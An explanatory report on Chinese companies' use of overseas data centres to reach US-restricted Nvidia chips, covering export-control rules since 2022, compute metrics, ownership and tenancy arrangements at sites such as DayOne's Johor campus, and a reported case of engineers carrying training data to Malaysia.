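# Chinese Use of Data Centres Abroad: Chip Export Controls, Power Limits, Military Computing and Data Sovereignty

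## AI chips, data centres and the American controls on selling them

Since October 2022 the United States has limited sales of its most powerful artificial-intelligence chips to China. Chinese companies still use these chips in data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand, Japan and other countries, where they rent, finance or run computing capacity that they could not legally buy and install at home. American officials call using the chips over a network "remote access". In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces US export controls, introduced a rule to restrict it.

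### What the hardware is

An AI chip is a processor that does a very large number of simple multiplications and additions at once. Most of the chips at issue come from Nvidia, a Californian company that started out making graphics chips for computer games. Its graphics processing units (GPUs) later proved suited to neural networks as well. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) traces the company's turn towards AI to 2012, when University of Toronto researchers used its chips for a program that learned to recognise what was in photographs. The first letter of a product name marks the generation. The A100 came out in 2020, the H100 and H200 belong to the later Hopper generation, and the B200 belongs to Blackwell, which Nvidia has since followed with Rubin.

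An AI chip's performance depends on how fast it does arithmetic, reads data from the memory packed beside it (its memory bandwidth) and exchanges results with other chips over its links, or interconnect. A chip that is fast at arithmetic but slow at either of the others spends much of its time waiting for data.

A server is a single computer. A typical AI server holds eight GPUs along with ordinary processors, storage and network cards, and one built around H100s draws about 10 kilowatts at full load. A cluster is hundreds or thousands of servers joined by a fast network so that one program can run across all of them. A data centre is the building, with its power supply and cooling, and it may house several clusters for several customers.

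The owner of a data centre building may not own the servers in it, and the servers' owner is often a cloud company that rents them to others. This arrangement is ordinary. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the world's AI hardware, notes in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic, the American developers of ChatGPT and Claude, get almost all of their computing power (compute) from cloud companies.

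### Training and inference

Training is the stage at which a developer builds a model from data. The model is a list of numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, which training adjusts a little at a time. Each group of chips takes a share of the training text and calculates how the numbers should change to predict that text better. The chips then exchange and combine their results, update the model and start on new text. A large training run repeats this hundreds of thousands of times.

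Training the largest openly published models of 2024 took roughly 4 × 10²⁵ operations. An H100 does at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training, so one chip would need nearly 1,300 years to train such a model. Sixteen thousand chips would need a month at their rated speed, and perhaps ten weeks at the 40 per cent or so of that speed that a big cluster might sustain in practice.

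Chips training a model also need to be close together. No chip can begin the next step until the slowest result has arrived, and developers split very large models across chips, which then exchange data many times within a single step. Links inside a server are much faster than links between servers, and links between distant buildings are slower still. Some developers have split training runs across sites, but this is harder to do well, and the usual arrangement is still thousands of linked chips in one place.

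Inference means running the finished model to answer users. Each question occupies only a few chips, or one server, and can be processed independently of the others, so a company can spread the work over many modest sites. Inference also needs a different balance of hardware than training, because the chips must read much of the model from memory to produce each word of an answer, and memory bandwidth tends to limit speed more than arithmetic does.

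### How to count computing power

BIS scores chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. It does twice as many 8-bit operations, which gives the same score. A B200 scores about 36,000. The aggregate TPP of a group of chips is the sum of their scores, so a thousand H100s have an aggregate TPP of about 15.8 million.

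Researchers more often count in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s with the same peak arithmetic speed as the chips being counted. A B200 is about 2.3 H100e (36,000 divided by 15,800). *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, uses 2.5 instead, which fits a faster configuration of the same chip that Nvidia sells in rack-sized systems. Two estimates of a Blackwell cluster may therefore differ by this much only because they use different conversions.

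A worse flaw of the H100e as a unit, which ChinaTalk concedes, is that it ignores memory. Nvidia's H20, a chip made for China, has about 15 per cent of an H100's arithmetic speed and so counts as 0.15 H100e, but its high memory bandwidth arguably makes it the better chip for inference. A total in H100e therefore understates how useful a stock of H20s is to a company that mainly serves users.

### The controls, 2022 to 2026

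Until the autumn of 2022, most Chinese companies could order Nvidia's best data-centre chip. That October, BIS began to require a licence to sell China chips that exceeded thresholds for both arithmetic speed and the speed of their links to other chips. This blocked sales of the A100 and the new H100. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had roughly the same arithmetic speed as the originals but slower links, and sold them to China legally for about a year. ChinaTalk calls them "barely downgraded" and blames the design of the control.

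In October 2023 BIS closed that route by limiting chips' arithmetic performance regardless of the speed of their links. A chip at or above 4,800 TPP now needed a licence, with tighter limits for small, densely packed chips. Nvidia could still sell the H20, which it had designed to score just under 2,400 TPP. Chinese customers bought roughly one and a half million H20s before April 2025, when the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence for that chip as well. This left Chinese buyers with weaker foreign chips, smuggled chips and domestic chips. Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, overtook Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power in China by rated speed, though Epoch AI cautions that this may not reflect performance in use.

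The Biden administration's last step, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, would have rationed advanced chips worldwide, with the largest allowances for close allies. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. BIS has since formally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide to the November 2026 rule by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

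The United States then loosened its controls. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 per cent of the proceeds going to the US government. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the change into law on 15 January 2026. The agency had previously applied a presumption of denial, meaning that it would normally refuse an application. It would now judge case by case any application to export to China a chip with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200, at about 15,800 TPP, falls within these limits, but the B200 does not.

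Under these strict conditions, an exporter had to certify that American customers would not wait longer for their chips, and that shipments to China and Macau would be no more than half the number shipped for use in the United States. An independent American laboratory had to test the chips. The Chinese recipient had to carry out know-your-customer checks to stop forbidden parties from using the chips remotely. The exporter also had to list remote users located in, or belonging to companies from, China, Russia, Iran and several other countries.

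The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) eased its licensing rules only for chips exported from the United States to users in China or Macau. It kept the presumption of denial for companies headquartered in China, or with a Chinese parent, that wanted the chips anywhere else. It therefore became possible for a Chinese company to get a licence for an H200 in Shanghai, but a licence for the same chip in its own data centre in Malaysia remained unlikely.

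The table compares the main chips. The purchase figures are ChinaTalk's, based on Epoch AI's data. The A100 figure is the least precise, because Nvidia sold that chip worldwide and the Chinese share is hard to separate.

| Nvidia chip | TPP (approx.) | H100e per chip | Legal sale to China | Estimated Chinese purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | 0.32 | Until October 2022 | 198,000 |
| A800 | 5,000 | 0.32 | Until October 2023 | 121,000 |
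| H800 | 15,800 | 1 | Until October 2023 | 116,000 |
| H20 | 2,370 | 0.15 | Without a licence until April 2025 | 1,495,000 |
| H200 | 15,800 | 1 | By licence since January 2026 | Not in ChinaTalk's count |
| B200 | 36,000 | 2.3 | Never | None legally |

As of early December 2026, US policy still allows H200 sales to China, but Nvidia is not selling any. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said on 17 November that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. It had sold $2.4 billion worth in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Three days after Kress spoke, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he did not expect the policy to change, according to International Business Times Australia's *Bessent Says Jensen Huang Never Came Up in Trump's China Talks*.

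Kress gave no reason for the halt. The cause may have been political pressure in Washington, where lawmakers were by then investigating how Nvidia's chips had reached China, or it may have been Beijing. Nvidia disclosed in August that the Chinese government had restricted some H200 sales, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, citing Reuters, puts the number of H200s waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland at about 600,000. That number is hard to reconcile with the $2.4 billion in revenue, which would come to $4,000 per chip, a small fraction of what an H200 sells for. Either Nvidia booked most of those sales in other quarters, or it had not booked them yet, or the count is too high. Financial Express also reports that several large Chinese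 internet companies had obtained about 10,000 H200s each, a useful number but small compared with the clusters that train leading models.

### Why Washington restricts the chips

BIS justifies the controls mainly by the chips' potential use in weapons. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), another law firm's guide, quotes the agency's finding that advanced chips "have the potential to enable military-intelligence and weapons of mass destruction" uses. The examples include nuclear weapons, hypersonic missiles and AI-directed electronic warfare. Because the finding concerns what the chips could do, BIS does not have to show that a particular buyer has used them in these ways.

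The second reason for the controls is to keep the American lead in AI. In the January 2026 rule, BIS cites the need to maintain American technological superiority. Morrison Foerster describes the controls since 2022 as an attempt to limit the compute Chinese companies can use to build frontier AI (the most capable models of the day) for both military and civilian purposes. On this reasoning, a Chinese shopping assistant trained on a hundred thousand H100s is also a problem, because the same cluster could train something else and because the lead is worth having for its own sake.

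The administration gave a different argument for allowing H200 sales. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), said in a press release that selling the chip under controlled conditions would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has made a fuller version of this argument for years. He says a ban gives Chinese chipmakers a protected home market and forces them to improve, while sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American products. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues that sales would instead boost China's chip industry. Both men have money at stake. They disagree about whether Chinese chipmakers advance faster with American competition or without it. The H200 episode has hardly tested this, because Beijing held the chips back to favour its own processors. If anything, Beijing's choice counts against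 Huang, because a government willing to turn away better chips will build up its own industry whether or not Washington sells.

### The gap

All of these steps governed hardware, by limiting who may buy a chip and where a seller may ship it. BIS did extend its controls beyond China's borders by applying them according to a buyer's ultimate parent, the company at the top of its ownership chain, so a Chinese firm could not avoid them by having its Malaysian subsidiary order B200s to Kuala Lumpur. But until November 2026 a Malaysian cloud company with no Chinese parent could in practice buy B200s without a US licence, install them, and rent time on them to a customer in Beijing.

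A customer renting chips by remote access logs in, uploads data and a program, and some weeks later downloads the trained model as a file. Distance hardly matters, because a signal makes the round trip between Kuala Lumpur and Beijing in well under a tenth of a second, and the heavy data traffic of training stays inside the cluster. No chip crosses a border after the first, lawful sale, whereas in diversion, or smuggling, someone physically moves controlled chips to a forbidden buyer. Whether the law treated such rentals as exports is disputed.

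In May 2025, BIS advised exporters to look harder at any data centre able to run more than 10 megawatts of AI servers, because such a site could train models for companies from countries of concern. Ten megawatts is enough to power about 1,000 H100 servers, which hold 8,000 chips. Morgan Lewis presents the guidance as advice on due diligence, however, and it set no general limit on renting computing power. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December 2026, the chairman, Tim Scott, was still citing reports of Chinese developers using advanced American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

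The usual measures of the controls' success do not count the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's leading AI computing power at the end of 2025, a share that had fallen over time. The estimate covers chips that Chinese customers bought, but not smuggled chips or computing power rented abroad.

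## What makes a data centre abroad Chinese: ownership, finance, operation and tenancy

A Chinese company may own, finance, operate or only rent the building or chips of a data centre abroad. News reports call a site "Chinese" in any of these cases, although the company's control varies widely between them. A company that owns its servers decides who logs in to them, while one that only owns a fifth of the landlord's shares has no access to the servers.

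### The four relations

Ownership means legal title to either the building or the chips. The owner of the building can sell it or refuse to renew a lease, but cannot access a tenant's machines. The owner of the chips can choose the software, hire or dismiss the people who run the servers, and, within the limits of export law, sell or move the hardware.

Finance covers loans, share purchases and advance payments. A lender usually has a claim on the hardware if the borrower defaults, and may set loan conditions on which customers the borrower can take. A shareholder has votes in the company. Customers that pay for capacity years ahead are harder to classify because they are both financiers and tenants.

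The day-to-day operation of a data centre involves two jobs, which different companies may do. A facility operator manages power, cooling and physical access. A systems operator installs software on the servers, creates user accounts, replaces failed parts and wipes disks, so it has the most direct control over users and data, whoever owns the hardware.

Tenancy is the right to use something for a period under a contract. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes co-location as an arrangement in which a landlord leases out space, power and cooling for other companies' servers. A Chinese tenant that brings its own servers to such a building owns all the computing hardware it uses. A tenant can also rent computing time on somebody else's chips, in which case it may hold little more than an account. Press reports use "renting" and "leasing" for both arrangements.

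| The Chinese company... | Who may log in | What the servers store | Whether it can shut the site off |
|---|---|---|---|
| owns the building | No say | No say | Can cut the power, at the price of breaking its leases |
| owns the chips | Decides | Decides | Can switch off its own servers; the landlord can still cut the power |
| finances the site | No direct say, though loan terms may exclude some customers | No say | Can call in a loan or stop paying |
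| operates the facility | Controls physical entry only | No say | Can cut power and cooling |
| operates the servers | Creates and deletes accounts | Can copy or wipe data that users have not encrypted | Can stop the machines |
| rents space | Decides, for its own servers | Decides | Can leave; the landlord can cut it off |
| rents computing | Chooses its own users, within the provider's rules | Chooses what to upload, but the provider holds the disks | Can leave; the provider can cut it off |

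Until November 2026 the US government mostly regulated ownership of the chips, and Chinese companies could generally rent them without a licence. Everyone involved therefore had a reason to write contracts in which the Chinese company owned nothing, so the legal form of these deals is weaker evidence than usual of who is in charge.

### DayOne: a Chinese parent that became a minority shareholder

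DayOne, a Singapore company, runs the largest known AI sites in Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore. It began as the international arm of GDS Holdings, a Shanghai company that is one of China's largest data-centre operators. GDS secured land in Johor's Nusajaya Tech Park in 2021 and set up the Singapore unit in 2022. The unit separated from GDS in January 2025 and took the name DayOne.

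DayOne filed for a New York share listing in October 2026, and its prospectus discloses its ownership history. According to The Business Times' *Singapore data centre operator DayOne opts for US IPO* (2026), GDS held 52.7 per cent until late 2024, when a funding round reduced its stake to 35.6 per cent. Further fundraising and a share buyback have since cut it to 19.4 per cent. GDS is now the third-largest shareholder, behind the investment firms Coatue and Hillhouse, which hold about 19.5 per cent each according to 智东西's *字节的算力供应商，要IPO了* (2026), a Chinese trade-press article on the filing.

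The site at Nusajaya therefore stopped being majority Chinese-owned partway through construction. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026) reports that land clearing began in June 2023 and that the first two buildings of the AI campus were running by the end of 2024. GDS held a majority stake for nearly all of that time, but only a minority stake by the time the other eight buildings opened.

*DayOne Closes $4.5B Series C as GDS' Overseas Unit Eyes $20B IPO* (Cole, 2026) still described DayOne as part of GDS in June 2026. Reuters (2025) had earlier reported that GDS was raising money for DayOne, and DayOne replied that the fundraising was independent of GDS. In January 2026 DayOne (2026) called itself "independent" and "Singapore-headquartered". DayOne is right as far as shares go, since GDS holds 19.4 per cent and cannot outvote the other shareholders. But a former parent can keep influence in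 other ways. 智东西 reports that DayOne attributed part of its recent losses to the cost of ending a customer-support arrangement with GDS, so GDS evidently kept dealing with some of DayOne's customers after it ceased to control the company.

DayOne's strongest link to China today is through its tenants. It rents out space, power and cooling by the megawatt to a few very large customers, typically for 10 to 15 years. The customers install and run their own servers and must pay for the capacity whether or not they use it. In the first half of 2026, 69.2 per cent of DayOne's revenue came from one customer, which the prospectus describes only as a global technology company with a leading short-video platform. The technology news site The Information, citing people familiar with the matter, identified the customer as ByteDance, the Beijing company that owns TikTok. By September 2026 ByteDance had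 committed to 838 megawatts at DayOne's sites in Malaysia, Thailand and Finland.

This tenancy is also older than DayOne's independence. GDS won business from ByteDance in China in 2020 and expanded into South-East Asia the following year, as TikTok was growing quickly there. ByteDance's share of DayOne's contracts should fall below half from 2027. For now, neither company can easily end the arrangement. DayOne could cut the power to ByteDance's halls, but it would lose most of its income. ByteDance would still owe rent on any halls it abandoned.

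### Bridge: a Western-backed landlord with tenants further down the chain

Bridge Data Centres has the third of the big Johor sites, MY06. Its backer is Bain Capital, an American private-equity firm, so any Chinese link is through tenancy alone. ChinaTalk lists the site among those with "likely Chinese" tenants, an inference from Epoch AI's data that no tenant has confirmed.

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American prosecutors are investigating, was at one point due to rent 68.4 megawatts of data-centre capacity in Malaysia from Bridge, an American-backed landlord. Had the deal gone ahead, Megaspeed would have housed its own servers there and might have rented computing to customers in China. Bridge would have dealt only with Megaspeed and might not have known who was using the servers.

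### Aolani: who pays for the chips that ByteDance rents

ByteDance's rental of computing from the cloud company Aolani is the most fully reported, although the larger part of it may never be finished. ByteDance has rented servers with H100 chips from Aolani in Malaysia since February 2025. In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported a much larger plan for 500 racks of Blackwell hardware in Malaysia, costing about $2.5 billion. At 72 chips a rack, that makes 36,000 B200s. Aolani would own and operate the racks, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*, and ByteDance would use them for research and development.

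Aolani is hard to assign to a single country. A group of investors that included K3 Ventures, a Singapore venture-capital firm, set it up in late 2023 under a Cayman Islands holding company, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*. Tom's Hardware has called it both a Malaysian operator and a Singapore-based company. Aolani says that its customers do not own the chips or have claims over them. The statement about claims matters as much as the one about ownership, because a customer that could seize the hardware if Aolani failed would be closer to a secured lender than to an ordinary renter.

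The reports are least clear about who was to fund the purchase. Aolani had roughly $100 million of hardware when it took on the purchase of about $2.5 billion. Initial payments had been made by March. Banks were to provide some of the rest, but lenders stopped about $500 million of credit after BIS issued the November rule, and ByteDance might now drop out, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia*. That credit was only a fifth of the cost. A large advance payment from ByteDance would explain much of the remainder, but nobody has reported one.

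Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, also made advance payments on that scale, about $4.2 billion to Megaspeed and other suppliers of computing. Reuters' *Megaspeed records show $13.3 billion in Nvidia AI chip contracts* lists a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems and an order worth $1.52 billion for 440. Both come to about $3.45 million a system, so if the systems were alike, the deposit covered the full price of the 615. On paper, Apex was a customer for computing and Megaspeed held the hardware, but a customer that pays for all the hardware in advance takes on much of an owner's risk. Reuters found nothing in the records to identify who eventually used the machines.

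### Tencent: rented chips in Japan and a cancelled lease in Indonesia

Tencent, the Chinese games and messaging company, agreed in December 2025 to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200 chips, according to Tan. This is a straightforward rental of computing, in which the Japanese provider controls the chips and servers and can shut them off.

Tencent's price comes to $80,000 a chip. The hardware for Aolani's cluster would cost around $70,000 a chip, or somewhat more. The comparison is rough, since Tencent's payment presumably also covers electricity, staff and the provider's profit. Tencent appears to be paying about what the machines would cost to buy, though someone else will own them when the contract ends. A company would normally want a discount for that, but Chinese companies could not legally buy B200s and so had little bargaining power.

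Chinese tenants also risk having the provider cancel their lease. Oracle, an American software and cloud company, has a site on Batam, an Indonesian island near Singapore, where Tencent had reportedly agreed to lease 100,000 chips for five years. ChinaTalk reports that Oracle cancelled the lease in early November 2026, after American officials expressed concern. BIS issued its rule only on 16 November, so Oracle gave way to pressure before the law required it to. An American company that needs its own government's goodwill is an unreliable landlord for Tencent. A Japanese or Malaysian one may resist pressure for longer, though it still depends on Nvidia for more chips.

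Oracle may not own the Batam building either. Oracle is DayOne's second-largest customer, accounting for about 15 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026. DayOne has a campus on Batam, but the published accounts do not show whether Oracle's chips are there.

### The applications to own chips abroad

ByteDance and Alibaba tried to own advanced chips outside China. According to ChinaTalk, they applied for licences to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. BIS returned every application without action, meaning it neither approved nor denied them. This had the same effect on the applicants as a denial, but BIS did not have to give its reasons.

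The applications became public on 19 November 2026, when Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in export-control law to release licensing records that BIS normally keeps confidential. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that exporters had applied to sell 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD AI chips to China, and that BIS had approved more than 879,000.

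Alibaba received approval for 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 chips it sought, while Tencent obtained all 150,000 it wanted, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*. Much of Alibaba's shortfall may be its share of the overseas applications, but the published totals are not detailed enough to confirm that.

ByteDance could rent B200s in Malaysia through Aolani but could not own H200s there, even though an H200 does less than half as much arithmetic. One reason to treat ownership more strictly is that an owner can move chips into China, and no outside company controls the owner's access to the machines. But licensing ByteDance's H200s would have let BIS set conditions, such as a list of everyone allowed to log in, whereas Aolani could normally import its chips into Malaysia without a licence. By refusing ownership and leaving rental alone,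 BIS steered ByteDance towards the arrangement it could monitor less closely.

American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so a Chinese company can hold licensed H200s there, but Beijing's import restrictions treat the city separately from the mainland. In August 2026 Chinese authorities let the first H200s through to ByteDance and Tencent but required most of each company's allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). If ByteDance installed H200s in a Hong Kong data centre, it would own AI hardware outside the mainland with the approval of both governments.

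### The known sites by region

South-East Asia has by far the most overseas computing power at sites with likely Chinese tenants. By ChinaTalk's count, DayOne's Nusajaya and Kempas sites and Bridge's MY06 have roughly 94 per cent of the total that Epoch AI tracks, and most of the rest is at Batam. There are smaller rentals elsewhere in Indonesia, where INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, has used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in a data centre and ByteDance was considering a cluster of more than 7,000 B200s.

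Thailand has examples of every relation. This year its government approved a TikTok project to add servers in the country at a total cost of 842 billion baht ($24.8 billion), according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026). ByteDance also rents space in Thailand from DayOne, which broke ground on a campus at Chonburi in 2025. Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei have set up and operate cloud zones there, groups of servers from which they sell computing to other businesses. Many of the users are Thai.

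Chinese cloud companies also run similar operations further afield. Alibaba opened one in Dubai in 2016, and Huawei opened one in Johannesburg in 2019. These are general-purpose clouds, and the presence of a Chinese operator is no evidence that they hold large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips. Goldman Sachs' *China’s AI Providers Expected to Invest $70 Billion in Data Centers* (2025) describes plans for more data centres across Asia, the Middle East and Latin America, but identifies no sites. The big Chinese cloud companies then still earned 90 to 95 per cent of their revenue at home. In December 2025, TikTok announced a large data centre in Ceará, in north-eastern Brazil, to be built with local partners.

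In Europe, the Chinese connection is mainly through DayOne. The trade publication Capacity reports that the company is making new investments in campuses at Lahti and Kouvola in Finland, one of the countries where ByteDance has leased space. DayOne (2026) also lists Spain among its ten markets, along with Tokyo and Kyushu in Japan. DayOne's role as operator makes a site Chinese-linked only if a 19.4 per cent shareholder is enough to establish that link.

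| Place and site | Chinese company and its relation | Chips, power or money | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johor, Malaysia: DayOne Nusajaya | ByteDance probably rents space; GDS owns 19.4% of DayOne | 473 MW for computing equipment | Operating |
| Johor: DayOne Kempas | ByteDance probably rents space; GDS owns 19.4% of DayOne | Part of DayOne's 1.4 GW of Johor bookings | Operating |
| Johor: Bridge MY06 | Unnamed tenants, probably Chinese | Not public | Operating |
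| Malaysia: Aolani | ByteDance rents computing | H100s; plan for 36,000 B200s | H100s in use since 2025; B200s in doubt |
| Batam, Indonesia: Oracle | Tencent was to rent computing | 100,000 chips | Oracle cancelled the lease, November 2026 |
| Indonesia: unnamed site | INF Tech rents computing | About 2,300 Blackwell chips | Operating, November 2025 |
| Indonesia: possible cluster | ByteDance would rent computing | Over 7,000 B200s | Under consideration, March 2026 |
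| Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand: own sites | ByteDance and Alibaba would own the chips | 1.12 million H200s | BIS returned the applications |
| Thailand: TikTok project | ByteDance finances and would probably own the servers | $24.8 billion | Government approval, 2026 |
| Chonburi, Thailand: DayOne | ByteDance probably rents space | Not public | Under construction |
| Thailand: cloud zones | Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent operate servers | Not public | Operating |
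| Japan: unnamed provider | Tencent rents computing | 15,000 B200s; $1.2 billion | Contract, December 2025 |
| Lahti and Kouvola, Finland: DayOne | ByteDance probably rents space | Not public | In development |
| Dubai: cloud region | Alibaba operates servers | Not public | Operating since 2016 |
| Johannesburg: cloud region | Huawei operates servers | Not public | Operating since 2019 |
| Ceará, Brazil: TikTok project | ByteDance would be the main user | Not settled | Announcement, December 2025 |

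### Who owns the chips at Nusajaya

Epoch AI lists the owner of Nusajaya, the largest site in the table, as unknown. It estimates that the site holds H100s and B300s (a later Blackwell chip) equivalent in total to 584,000 H100s.

DayOne has disclosed that its customers bring their own servers, and its biggest customer is almost certainly ByteDance. But ByteDance could not legally have bought those AI chips for Malaysia without a licence, which BIS usually refused. There are two possible lawful explanations. ByteDance's own machines may be ordinary servers, while the AI chips belong to other tenants. This would fit The Information's account that the leased capacity handles video and shopping transactions. Or a cloud company with no Chinese parent may own the chips and rent time on them to ByteDance, as Aolani does elsewhere in Malaysia. Both could be true in different buildings. The second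 would better explain why so much AI hardware has gone into a campus whose landlord depends on ByteDance, but this is a guess from the pattern of the business, and no published contract confirms it.

Epoch AI's methods cannot settle whether a data centre abroad is Chinese. Epoch AI estimates a site's power and chips from satellite and drone images, cooling equipment and company disclosures, but cooling equipment does not show who owns the servers. It also groups nearby buildings into one data centre when they share a hardware owner or a facility operator. Nusajaya counts as one data centre because DayOne operates all of it, so the chips there may have several owners. DayOne has ten customers in Johor.

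DayOne has also not identified two customers that the US Department of War has designated as "Chinese military companies", a label that does not by itself bar them from renting space. The public knows of them only because DayOne sought to sell shares in New York and had to warn investors about the risk in its prospectus. Bridge and Aolani have filed no such prospectus. The November rule gives existing providers until mid-February 2027 to obtain licences for supplying large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Applicants will have to tell BIS who their customers are, but BIS does not ordinarily publish this information.

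## How a Chinese company trains a model in another country

To train a model abroad, a Chinese company has to find chips to rent, sign a contract, get its data to the site, run the job and bring the finished model back to China. The most detailed public account of one such job is a Wall Street Journal report by Huang and Lin (2025), *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs*. It names neither the Chinese developer nor the data centre, and its sources are people involved in the work and a company registry document.

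In early March 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. Together the drives held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video clips. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre, and the engineers planned to train a model there and take it back to China.

### Finding chips and signing for them

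Chips were easy to rent in the region that spring. Malaysia imported $3.4 billion worth of AI chips and other processors from Taiwan in March and April 2025, more than in the whole of 2024. Huang and Lin describe a fund, with $5 million from the director of a Malaysian family office, that signed up customers in China, Singapore and Indonesia before buying hundreds of Nvidia servers for a Malaysian site. A Beijing technology company took over a lease on 200 AI servers that a Malaysian data centre had set aside for an American cloud company. New capacity has been scarcer since late November 2026, when Nvidia paused server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to The Thaiger's *Nvidia pauses AI server shipments to Thailand over US export rule*.

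The developer with the hard drives had used the same data centre since July 2024, through a subsidiary in Singapore. Late that year, as Nvidia and its vendors began to audit chip users more strictly, the data centre's operator asked the developer to work through a Malaysian entity instead, which both companies thought might attract less scrutiny. The developer registered a company in Kuala Lumpur, with three Malaysian citizens as directors and an offshore holding company as its parent.

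American sales rules took the buyer's ultimate parent company into account, so the new company could help only if the supplier checked only the name on the contract.

### Why the owner wants years

Chinese companies typically lease capacity in overseas data centres that non-Chinese companies own and operate, according to a November 2025 Financial Times article that The Irish Times also published as *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips*. The two sides of such a lease want different things because a training run lasts weeks or months, while the owner must pay for the servers upfront and they lose value whenever Nvidia releases a faster generation.

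At rough 2025 prices, an eight-chip H100 server costs $300,000 and each chip rents for $2 an hour. A server rented for every hour of the year earns about $140,000, so the owner needs more than two years to recover the purchase price, even before paying for electricity, space and interest. A customer who leaves after three months has paid about $35,000.

Owners therefore ask for commitments of several years, often on take-or-pay terms like those that DayOne sets its tenants. The research firm Sacra describes a $6.3 billion agreement of this type as "downside protection" for CoreWeave, an American cloud company. Owners can also borrow against a signed contract. ByteDance can accept such terms because it will have another model to train, or users to serve, when a training run ends. A start-up may have to rent from a larger company that already holds a long lease, which adds another intermediary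 between Nvidia and the chips' user.

### Why the engineers flew

Eighty terabytes is 640 trillion bits. A connection running at one gigabit (a billion bits) a second would take about 7.4 days to carry that much data, and one running at ten gigabits a second would take about 18 hours.

The engineers, however, had concluded that sending so much data over the internet could take months. At about 100 megabits a second, it would take 74 days. They may have expected no faster connection between China and Malaysia, where their traffic would share international lines with everyone else's. A dedicated fast line would have solved the problem, but the company would have had to arrange and pay for one. China's limits on sending data abroad may have been another reason not to use the internet, though Huang and Lin mention only speed.

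If the journey took a day from door to door, the suitcases moved data at an average of 7.4 gigabits a second. Copying would add some hours at each end. Each drive held about 1.3 terabytes, which an ordinary hard drive can read in two or three hours, and the engineers could read many drives at once. No hard drive on sale in 2025 held even 40 terabytes, so Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives*, a widely repeated version of the story, is wrong to put 80 terabytes on each drive, or 4.8 petabytes in all.

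On a trip the year before, the engineers had packed all the drives in one piece of luggage. This time they spread them over four suitcases to avoid raising suspicion at Malaysian customs. After the report appeared, Malaysia's trade ministry said it was checking whether anyone had broken domestic law, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025). The ministry said Malaysian law did not class servers with Nvidia chips as controlled goods, and data centres were free to make their own commercial decisions.

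### Running the job and bringing the weights home

Before the trip, the engineers spent more than eight weeks refining the data and adjusting the training program, because they knew major changes would be hard once the data had left China. Mistakes on rented chips are also expensive. If the 300 servers held the usual eight chips each, the company was renting 2,400 chips. At $2 an hour each, they would cost about $115,000 a day, even when the program had crashed.

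Once the data is in place, engineers can start and monitor the training run from anywhere. The program saves a copy of the partly trained model at intervals, so if a chip fails, they lose hours of work rather than weeks.

Huang and Lin do not specify the type of chip. If the chips were H100s running at 40 per cent of their rated speed, in three months they could have done about a fifth of the computation used to train the largest open models of 2024. The servers would have drawn about 3 megawatts, well below the 10 megawatts at which BIS, two months after the flight, advised exporters to examine a data centre more closely. But their aggregate TPP, about 38 million, would have been about three times the threshold in the November 2026 rule, which The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives as 12 million.

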